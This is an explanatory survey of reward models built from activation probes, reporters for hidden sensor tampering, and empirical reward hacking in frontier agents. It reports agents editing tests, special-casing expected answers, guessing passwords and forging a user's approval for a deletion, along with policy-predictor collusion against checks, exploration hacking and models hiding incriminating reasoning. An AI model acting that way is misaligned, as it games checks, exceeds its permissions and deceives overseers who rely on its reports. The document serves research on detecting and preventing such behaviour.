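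The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a more reliable one. This happened in reinforcement learning and also when the researchers merely picked the best of several samples. Policies can exploit even silly errors in a reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologising, and training collapsed.

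### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues' work on Gemma's factual errors is the fullest experiment so far with a reward read from activations. It uses four probes. One finds the parts of a response that make a checkable claim, such as a name or a date, and another estimates how likely the claim is to be false. If that likelihood is high enough, the model chooses whether to stand by, retract or correct the claim. The other two probes score the result, one for corrections and one for retractions.

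In one response, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail-signalling business in 2005. It then said it wasn't aware of any such case in 2005 and that the reader should check. The model was right to retract the claim, because the real decision came in 2019. Retracting is easier than correcting because the model doesn't need to know the right answer. The team therefore capped the reward for a retraction at 0.65 and adjusted a penalty during training to keep corrections at about 60% of attempts. Both scoring probes read the frozen copy of Gemma.

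The headline result, 58% fewer false claims, combines three effects. These are averages over three training runs, with the model choosing the best of 32 attempts at each flagged claim:

| Stage | False claims per response | Share of the original removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, writing without interruption | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with corrections placed in the text as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
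| After counting the claims that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the reduction in false claims occurs because the model makes fewer of them once its own corrections appear earlier in the response. Much of this effect does not require training. Prasad and colleagues found that placing corrections in the untrained Gemma's responses removed 24.9% of false claims in this way. With one attempt per claim instead of 32, the whole system removed about 31% of false claims before training and about 57% after, so training on the probes' scores accounts for roughly 25 percentage points.

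The policy also learned to abandon true claims, which the team had presumably not wanted. When the second probe flagged a true claim, Gemma stood by it about 38% of the time before training but almost never afterwards, and the trained model wrongly retracted or altered nearly one true claim per response. Standing by a claim earned no reward, and the two scoring probes had been trained only on cases in which the original claim was false, so a fluent retraction of a true claim could score well. The team's 58% figure is already net of this damage, but the behaviour is a small example of a policy adapting to cases absent from its reporter's training data.

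### A cheap copy of an outside judge

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data for the four probes by searching the web, checking about five million claims and grading about 660,000 attempts to retract or correct the false ones. A reward from these probes is therefore a less expensive approximation of an outside judge's grades. If Gemini regularly accepted a popular myth, the labels would repeat the mistake, and the final results would not reveal it, because Gemini graded those too. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand, which protects somewhat against careless grading but less against a rare, systematic error.

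So the experiment leaves open whether such a reward can avoid its judge's mistakes. Researchers could test this by putting a known, systematic mistake into the labels and checking whether the trained policy repeats it.

Gemma's activations contributed something that simpler methods did not. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's own written grades made more false claims than before. Fine-tuning Gemma directly on the labelled corrections and retractions gave a 39.4% reduction, although the team evaluated only one such run.

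The team estimated that its reward was about 90 times cheaper than asking Gemini during training, but this leaves out the cost of the labels for the probes. At 3.5 cents per Gemini search and one search per request, the labels would have cost roughly $60,000. Including them makes the first training run about five times cheaper than using Gemini. Later runs could reuse the probes.

Prasad and colleagues also found that the scoring probes worked as well on the trained policy's activations as on the frozen copy's. They take this as a sign that probes can survive training, but another possible explanation is that training hardly changed the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary run with several other models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning. These models' activations pointed in almost exactly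 the same direction as the original models', with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction. The paper notes that models this similar to their originals can't be used to test whether probes still work after a model's activations have changed.

### Probes as rewards in other tasks

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applied the same recipe to a goal measurable without a judge. The team trained one model to write programming puzzles for another to practise on. A puzzle counts as useful if the second model solves it in one to three of eight attempts. Making those attempts for every new puzzle is slow, so the team used a probe on a frozen copy of the puzzle writer to predict the outcome.

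The probe was only about 65% accurate on a balanced test, but training on its scores raised the share of useful puzzles from 10.1% to 20.0%. The team confirmed this by having the second model attempt the new puzzles. Evidently a mediocre probe can be a good reward if the outputs it wrongly favours don't score higher than real successes. However, about 74% of the new puzzles were about sorting, compared with 32% before. The probe scores each puzzle separately, so the reward does not fall when the puzzles become repetitive. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the share about sorting only to 69% and the share of useful puzzles to 17.3%. In a small further test, the team trained an extra probe on the first one's mistakes and avoided most of the repetition.

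A student project at Stanford got a much worse result with a much more accurate probe. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) used a game in which a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The probe read the activations at the end of the model's reasoning and predicted whether its answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.98. When Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as the only reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 training steps, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

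The exploit was easy to see in a second run that began from a less trained model. Correct solutions in the probe's training data tended to use orderly phrases such as "step by step", so the probe partly learned to detect that style. After training, every response contained at least three of seven such features, compared with 15% of responses from a model trained on correct answers. One response used all four numbers in an expression equal to 84, when the target was 25. A frozen reader would not necessarily prevent this, because the policy can change its style by writing different words.

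The same probe was useful in more limited roles. Choosing the best of 16 answers by its score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Training also remained stable when Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by that of an exact answer checker, or used the probe only to choose which attempts the model learned from. These two training methods work because the checker limits the reward for a wrong answer. The SmartVault's owner has no such checker for hidden thefts, and would have little need for the reporter if one existed.

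This is weak evidence about large models because the reward experiments used a model with only half a billion parameters and a single arithmetic game. The project also reloaded its reader from the latest version of the policy each round, despite calling it frozen, so the design mixes the effects of changes in the text with those of changes in the activations.

A stronger study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026), used a four-billion-parameter model and repeated each experiment ten times. In the main task, the policy wrote programs and could cheat by replacing the function that tested them. The researchers penalised the policy whenever a probe or an AI judge detected cheating, but it still learned to cheat in most runs.

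For comparison, the team simulated detectors by taking the correct labels and flipping some of them at random. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. The rewards suggest why. A cheating program earned 3.5 if the detector missed it and 0.5 if the detector caught it. When a 90%-accurate detector misses at random, cheating earns

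0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25. But if all the missed programs share some feature, a policy that cheats only in that way earns 3.5 every time. Wong and colleagues conclude that making a detector robust may matter more than making it accurate.

Their probes read the policy's activations during training, and training on such a detector can change the activations it reads. However, the policy first learned to cheat in ways the probes had missed from the start. The team also tried discarding the attempts the probes flagged instead of penalising them. This gave the policy less information about how to avoid the probes, but the policy still found the cheats they already missed.

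The incentive to exploit a mistake depends partly on how hard it is to succeed honestly. Without a detector, every run on hard programming problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on easier ones. This fits Goodfire's explanation of its own success, that changing behaviour was easier for Gemma than evading the probes. That explanation is less reassuring when a planner has a very difficult task, because faking the result may then be the easiest way to score well.

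Wong and colleagues also studied invented facts, so their work is a useful comparison with the Gemma experiment. Their policy wrote short biographies and was rewarded for including more facts, so it learned to make them up. The probe had detected 68% of bad responses in its training data, but it detected only about 30% of those that emerged as the policy learned. Even an improved probe reduced the fabrication only slightly, while the best AI judge eliminated it. One plausible reason the results differ is that Prasad and colleagues trained their scoring probes on hundreds of thousands of graded attempts at the exact task they rewarded, whereas the biography probe had learned from other material, and developers have no such graded examples for hidden thefts.

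### Whether to train on internal signals at all

Some critics think developers should never use such rewards. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on what they learn by analysing how the model produced it. Developers need that analysis to discover misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

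To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose 10% of models come out of training secretly deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of those without ever flagging an honest model. If developers keep the detector out of training, a model that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being deceptive. If they train on the detector, suppose half of the would-be deceptive models become honest and the other half learn to pass. A model that passes then has a 5% chance of being deceptive, so training on the detector has increased the risk. If training instead made 95% of the would-be deceptive models honest, the risk would be 0.5%, and training on the detector would be the better choice.

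Training on a proxy for good behaviour can produce good behaviour, but it also partly rewards hidden misbehaviour, and nobody knows the proportion of the two effects. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, recognises both and tentatively argues for being more open to such training.

Supporters of this research point out that all training uses proxies. Rewarding outputs can teach a model to look good without being good, yet few people would give up training on outputs. Supporters add that some goals may be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals. For example, behaviour alone cannot show whether a scheming model acted well only because it knew it was in training. They also question how much developers would lose by training on interpretability tools, since the tools are not yet reliable enough to serve as a final test of safety. Goodfire, which has a commercial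 interest in this debate, wants to guide training by understanding what a model is learning.

Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, offers the human brain as a precedent. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward apparently responds to beliefs and not only to what people see. People can learn to steer their attention away from whatever triggers an unpleasant feeling while still understanding the facts, so Byrnes does not claim that a reward that responds to beliefs makes compassion reliable.

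One compromise is to train on some detectors and keep others for testing. This works only if the detectors have different weaknesses. When Wong and colleagues trained policies against one AI judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, so the policies had found mistakes that the judges shared. These judges evaluated programs rather than activations, and the team suggests that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate.

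## Sensor tampering compared with other ways outcomes go wrong

Even if a planner could never find a plan on which the reporter gave a false answer, however extensive its search, the SmartVault's owner might still dislike the result, because true answers correct the reward only where appearances are misleading.

Let *M* be the score that a plan gets from the measurements alone, *S* the score it gets from true answers to the owner's questions, and *V* what the outcome is really worth to the owner. The error in the camera-only reward then has two parts:

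*M* − *V* = (*M* − *S*) + (*S* − *V*).

If the vault fakes its camera feed while a thief takes the diamond, *M* is 1 and both *S* and *V* are 0. The error is all in *M* − *S*, and a truthful reporter removes it. If the vault instead permanently welds its door shut with the diamond inside, *M* and *S* are both 1, but a diamond that nobody can reach is worth little to its owner. This error is in *S* − *V*, which the reporter does not change. *S* − *V* can matter more once *M* − *S* is gone, because a planner that can no longer gain by faking the feed may choose plans like welding the door.

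Roger and colleagues make a similar distinction. They treat measurement tampering as one type of specification gaming, in which a system scores well by its designers' measure without doing what they wanted. In one of their examples, a website's designers measure how long users stay because they can't measure satisfaction directly. An AI could tamper with the measurement by writing false entries in the visit log. It could also fill the site with material that people can't stop scrolling through and later regret. That would be specification gaming without tampering, because the log would be accurate but the time users spent on the site wouldn't reflect their satisfaction.

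### Seven bad outcomes

The verdicts below assume that the reporter truthfully answers every question on which the predictor has information.

| What goes wrong | Example | Does the reporter remove it from the reward? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor | The vault loops old footage | Yes | People understand the question of whether the footage shows the room |
| Staged scene before a working sensor | A glass replica sits on the pedestal | Yes, if the questions concern the room as well as the camera | The camera really is working |
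| People deceived or altered | A guard vouches for the diamond after someone lies to or manipulates the guard | Partly | People can recognise a lie or an impostor, but not influence that works in ways they don't understand |
| Harm nobody asked about | A trap injures a visitor outside the frame | Only after someone adds the question | The reporter answers only what people ask |
| Harm people lack concepts for | The plan damages something of value that nobody has yet thought of | No | Nobody can phrase the question or recognise the answer |
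| Harm beyond the forecast | A chemical weakens the building over decades | No | The predictor may never have worked it out |
| True report about the wrong goal | The vault welds its door shut | No | The answers are right and the scoring rule is wrong |

People can sometimes move a case up the table. Once someone has thought of the welded door, they can ask the reporter whether the owner will be able to take the diamond out, and include the answer in the scoring rule. This is ordinary goal specification. The reporter makes it easier because people no longer have to build a sensor for every fact they care about, but it doesn't help them think of the question.

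### The ordinary history behind a good-looking scene

The "yes" verdicts depend on what Christiano and colleagues require of narrow elicitation. Suppose a powerful AI is running things and the cameras show people who look safe. Our simple explanation is that the AI met these people's needs, they went on living normally, and working sensors recorded them. But the same footage could have other causes. The recordings might not come from the camera, or the figures might be automata. They might also be real people, either actors trained to look happy or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

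In each of these substitutes, someone had to do extra work to make the scene look normal, because a video can show almost anything and would show people going about their business only if someone made sure it did. The reporter only has to reject the simple story when it is false. Christiano and colleagues would accept even "it just happened by chance" as an explanation of what happened instead.

An example shows where this requirement stops. Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he answers 7. People expect no explanation beyond chance. If tiny machines in Bob's brain had tipped him towards 7 by altering the electric field around a neuron, "randomness" would still be an acceptable answer to why he chose it. People don't understand the detailed chemistry of neurons either, and they would treat the machines' effect as noise, as they do those other causes.

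Now Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People can explain this by saying that Bob learned the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. They may not know how memory works, but their explanation refers to a real process in his brain. If someone had replaced that part of his brain with a machine that worked out the answer and made him say it, it would be unambiguously wrong to report that Bob answered because he learned it at school. Although both cases involve machines in Bob's head, the reporter has to expose them only in the second, where they make a human explanation false.

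The same approach can avoid some arguments about definitions. If an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms, people can ask why it looks like a strawberry, though Christiano and colleagues don't expect a reporter to settle whether it is "really" one. A strawberry from a field came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The assembled strawberry has no such history, and the reporter should not report one.

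This is a modest standard, but Christiano and colleagues think it might be enough for their plan, which is to keep people safe and leave the harder questions to those people. In a future that is going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy, so if that is unclear, something has already gone wrong.

### An advertisement that works five years later

People can be alive and healthy even while someone else steers them toward conclusions chosen for them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. The marketer picks a ten-second advertisement to show you, and five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your time to making them.

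A truthful reporter might not report anything wrong. The advertisement was real, you watched it, and you thought about your values for five years in what looked like the usual way. Nobody replaced you or falsified a recording. As with the machines that tipped Bob towards 7, you have no explanation of your own for the link between those ten seconds and your later opinions, so there is nothing for the link to contradict. Narrow elicitation can't distinguish noise in the environment from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

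This affects the reward if developers score outcomes by what people eventually think of them, because your future self would approve of the paperclips. Christiano and colleagues considered a more ambitious reporter that could tell you when something you would disapprove of was influencing you. They doubted that the methods they were exploring could produce one, so they looked for ways to score the future without it.

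### Judging one day and handing over

The proposal starts from the idea that people can judge the near future quite well. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock your door tonight. It predicts what you would be like tomorrow under each choice, and you compare the two versions with the reporter's help. If one version missed a meal, you will probably prefer the other. You don't try to work out where either choice leads in the long run.

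You then delegate to the person you prefer, *H*₁, who is usually a version of yourself a day older but could be someone you consider wiser. The AI predicts whom *H*₁ would choose from the futures it is considering, and that choice is *H*₂. After many rounds, the AI takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best. Later delegates have had time to learn and reflect, so they can hold opinions about matters you don't yet understand.

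A long chain of handovers has many points where an error can enter. One handover a day for five years makes about 1,825 handovers. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one such error would be about 17%. Christiano and colleagues accept the risk because people already face it. Your choices today affect who you will be tomorrow, and any hope that you will eventually reach good conclusions depends on what they call "the same bucket brigade".

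They also don't expect an AI to predict in detail what distant people will want. The AI would keep people safe and acquire resources and influence for them to use once they had decided what they wanted. This assumes, among other things, that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while the AI pursues complex plans, and that we would accept a future in which AI mostly waits for us to make up our minds.

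If you delegate evaluation to your future self, the AI might find it easier to make that person delighted with very little than to gain resources in a competitive economy. The proposed remedy is to have each future evaluated by someone who doesn't live in it. If a plan would leave you poor but blissfully satisfied, a version of you from a different future would score it, using the AI's forecasts and the reporter's answers. Manipulating the people inside a future would then not raise its score. However, the evaluator may have different preferences from those people, which Christiano and colleagues list among several serious complications.

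### Comparing futures that look equally good

None of this stops the advertisement. You are well fed on the day after you see it and on every later day, so each handover looks fine. You can detect the marketer's influence because the result is unusual. Beforehand, you had no strong preference among the many advertisements you could have seen, and after almost any of the others, you would think that a world devoted to paperclips would be bad.

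Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest averaging over futures that look equally good to you now. Say there are 1,000 possible advertisements, and only the one the marketer chose would convert you. If the converted version of you gives the paperclip world a score of 1 and the other 999 versions give it 0, that world's average score is 0.001. The averaging doesn't require you to know how the advertisement worked or that anyone was manipulating you.

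To apply this against a human marketer or a rival AI, your own AI would have to consider what the attacker might have done instead. It might know only that an attacker exists and is choosing carefully, and be unable to list the attacker's options. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that answering such "what if" questions will still be an open problem after someone solves narrow elicitation.

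Averaging can also give the wrong answer when nobody is attacking. People evolved to breathe a particular mixture of gases. Suppose that most other breathable mixtures would damage their judgement, but too slowly for an observer to notice. An average of people's conclusions across all the atmospheres an AI could create would then favour those of people with damaged judgement. Christiano and colleagues would let an argument override the average, such as the argument that one atmosphere is closest to the conditions in which people have always lived. They expect cautious, fairly simple reasoning to be enough here, since no opponent is searching for cases where it fails.

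They called the averaging idea their "current best guess" in 2021 and said that formalizing it presented "a ton of complications". In their argument, it serves only as a reason not to reject a method of elicitation merely because it can't detect subtle manipulation.

### How far tampering detection alone could go

Redwood Research's case for detecting tampering depends much less on the distant future. Roger and colleagues argue that, for many tasks, detecting tampering would let people oversee AI systems they could not otherwise oversee. Developers would install several sensors for each important consequence, which would be reliable unless tampered with, and then train the AI not to tamper with them.

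Roger and colleagues give the example of AIs that run a power plant. The worst likely failures are concrete and happen soon. The AIs might hack the meters, or buy electricity elsewhere and resell it instead of generating any. Redundant measurements would reveal these failures unless the AIs tampered with those too. Roger and colleagues think detecting tampering would solve narrow elicitation in nearly all average cases, which is a lower standard than ARC's requirement that a solution work in the worst case.

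The method covers only concrete outcomes that are clear to people and that sensors can record soon enough to use in training, perhaps within a week. Some of these outcomes are expensive to measure. AI safety research may fall outside these limits. If people can recognise good research only once someone has a complete solution, an AI could quietly avoid producing good research while every measurement of its work remained accurate.

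Some single actions could be catastrophic, and learning afterwards that the sensors were accurate would not help. For these actions, Roger and colleagues would apply the detector to the forecast before the AI acts, as in the SmartVault, and let an overseer decide whether the AI should go ahead. To make this practical for every action, the predictor could also forecast the overseer's decision.

The check's value depends on whether its failures coincide with the AI's attempts to seize control. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is such an attempt, and that the check fails 1% of the time. If the two are unrelated, about one action in a million is an attempt that gets through. But if the predictor and the policy cooperate so that the check fails exactly when the policy makes its attempt, every attempt gets through, even though the check still works more than 99% of the time. Roger and colleagues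 mention this kind of collusion and aren't sure that the countermeasures are workable.

Training can fail even when oversight is accurate. A model that never tries the actions its developers would reward gives the training algorithm nothing to reinforce. Researchers call this exploration hacking when the model avoids those actions deliberately, and a perfectly accurate reward does not prevent it.

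### Soares's objection and Christiano's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a more basic criticism in July 2022. He argued that most alignment research, including ARC's, neglected a "hard bit" of the problem. He expected AI systems at some point to become much more capable across many areas at once, which he called the sharp left turn. He did not expect their alignment to carry over as well as their capabilities, and thought the turn would probably break many of the safety properties they had shown before it.

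He saw two ways this could defeat a reporter. First, the new abilities might not come from gradient descent, the process the reporter's designers were watching. Human technology, similarly, advanced suddenly because knowledge accumulated in culture, while our genes barely changed. Second, the system's concepts might quickly become unreadable. He compared the designers to someone who scans mammals' brains throughout their evolution and has more or less decoded what they see. The scans could stop being informative just as one species began to think in a new way. To keep up, a reporter would have to understand an alien mind, and developers might be unable to build one that capable until they already had the dangerous systems.

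This objection is to the table's assumption that the reporter is truthful. If the objection is right, developers could not rely even on the reporter's verdict on looped footage when they most needed it.

Christiano replied in a comment that ARC already studies abilities that arise outside gradient descent, such as those of learned optimisers or of patterns inside a network that compete like organisms. He thought some of these were real problems but saw no reason any of them should be fatal. He argued that an AI that was aligned when it began to improve its own thinking would try to stay aligned, though it might fail, much as people might fail to align the AI systems they build.

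He also disputed the idea that a reporter would have to interpret an unfamiliar mind. Developers would update the reporter at every small step of training, so the question is whether a good reporter before a step can lead to a good one after it. His main objection was that the sharp left turn was too vague. He asked for a description of what an AI would be computing after such a turn, specific enough to check whether a reporter would stop tracking it.

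Another commenter answered that making a vague difficulty precise may be the hard part of the problem, and that a programme built around failures people can describe will systematically miss the others. Christiano said that by "concrete" he meant illustrated with examples, not "formalised". He also said that existing strategies failed for much more basic reasons, before any sharp left turn became relevant. They disagree about how much weight to give a danger that nobody can yet illustrate, and experiments on weaker systems can't easily resolve this.

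### What current agents do

Experiments can show which failures occur in today's agents. Coding agents can cheat on a program's tests with or without tampering. *The Verification Horizon* lists altering the tests, or the system that runs them, separately from writing a program that fits only the visible tests. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) also uses separate checks for edited test files and for answers written directly into the program.

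Suppose an agent has to write a function that adds two numbers, and the test checks only 2 + 3. The agent could change the test to accept any result, which is tampering. Or it could leave the test alone and write a function that returns 5 for 2 and 3 but does nothing useful otherwise. The test result would then be accurate, since the function did return 5. If people asked a reporter only whether the test was intact, they would discover the first trick and miss the second. To catch the second, somebody would also have to think of asking whether the function can add 4 and 9, even though that question is easy to understand.

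Larger projects offer more ways to pass a check without tampering with it. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults, counts cases in which an agent deliberately restores a service temporarily instead of fixing it permanently. *SpecBench* (2026) studies software of up to 110,000 lines, where the cheating comes from poor architecture, with features built in isolation, rather than from manipulated tests.

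Agents use such tricks most often when they have no honest way to succeed. *Truthgate* (2026) uses tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding problems that nobody can pass legitimately. Frontier models often pass them anyway by editing the tests, redefining "equals" so that a comparison succeeds, or special-casing the expected answer. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the rates were 13.3% and 3.8%.

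Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, has some of the most detailed figures on training itself:

| Behaviour | Where | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task, and training rewarded it | Coding tasks in training | About 0.06% of episodes |
| Attempted this, whether or not training rewarded it | Coding tasks shared with recent models | Roughly 20% |
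| Gave a final report that contradicted what it had done | Training tasks shared with earlier models | 0.18% |
| Exploited flaws, for instance by searching for answer files or tampering with the software environment | New computer-use tests | About 15% |
| Tried to guess login details it did not have | Computer-use tests with a login screen | 100% |

Only the false reports are clearly false measurements. An agent that finds a hidden answer submits a correct answer, so the checker's verdict is accurate even though the agent did not do the work. The 15% figure combines tampering with other exploits. The rows also come from different tasks, and the check for false reports flags only clear-cut cases. The numbers show that both kinds of failure occur, but not which is more common.

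A report can be true even when training rewards the wrong goal. For example, a small fraction of training tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password. Models that guessed common passwords, such as "admin123", got further and earned more reward, and the habit spread to other tasks. No sensor was wrong, and a reporter asked whether the model had completed its task would truthfully have answered "yes". To fix the goal, Anthropic audited every computer-use environment, found that about half rewarded exploits or left room for them, and removed those from later training runs until it could improve them.

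A model has also falsified evidence in real use. When Anthropic's staff used Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. In one case, the software required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation in which the user gave it. The approval was the measurement in this case. The forgery was visible in the conversation record, so it could be caught without access to the model's latent knowledge.

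OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether models will attack the testing system when an assigned problem is too hard. Each problem required the model to break into a computer and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI hid a second string in the surrounding test machinery, where it was easier to reach. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the hidden string in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest problems and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks, so these rates don't describe normal use.

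Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, as writing that he does "not find it encouraging" when specific misbehaviours fall from a high rate to about zero between one model and the next. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted targets and provides limited evidence about other tasks. It also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading what a model writes.
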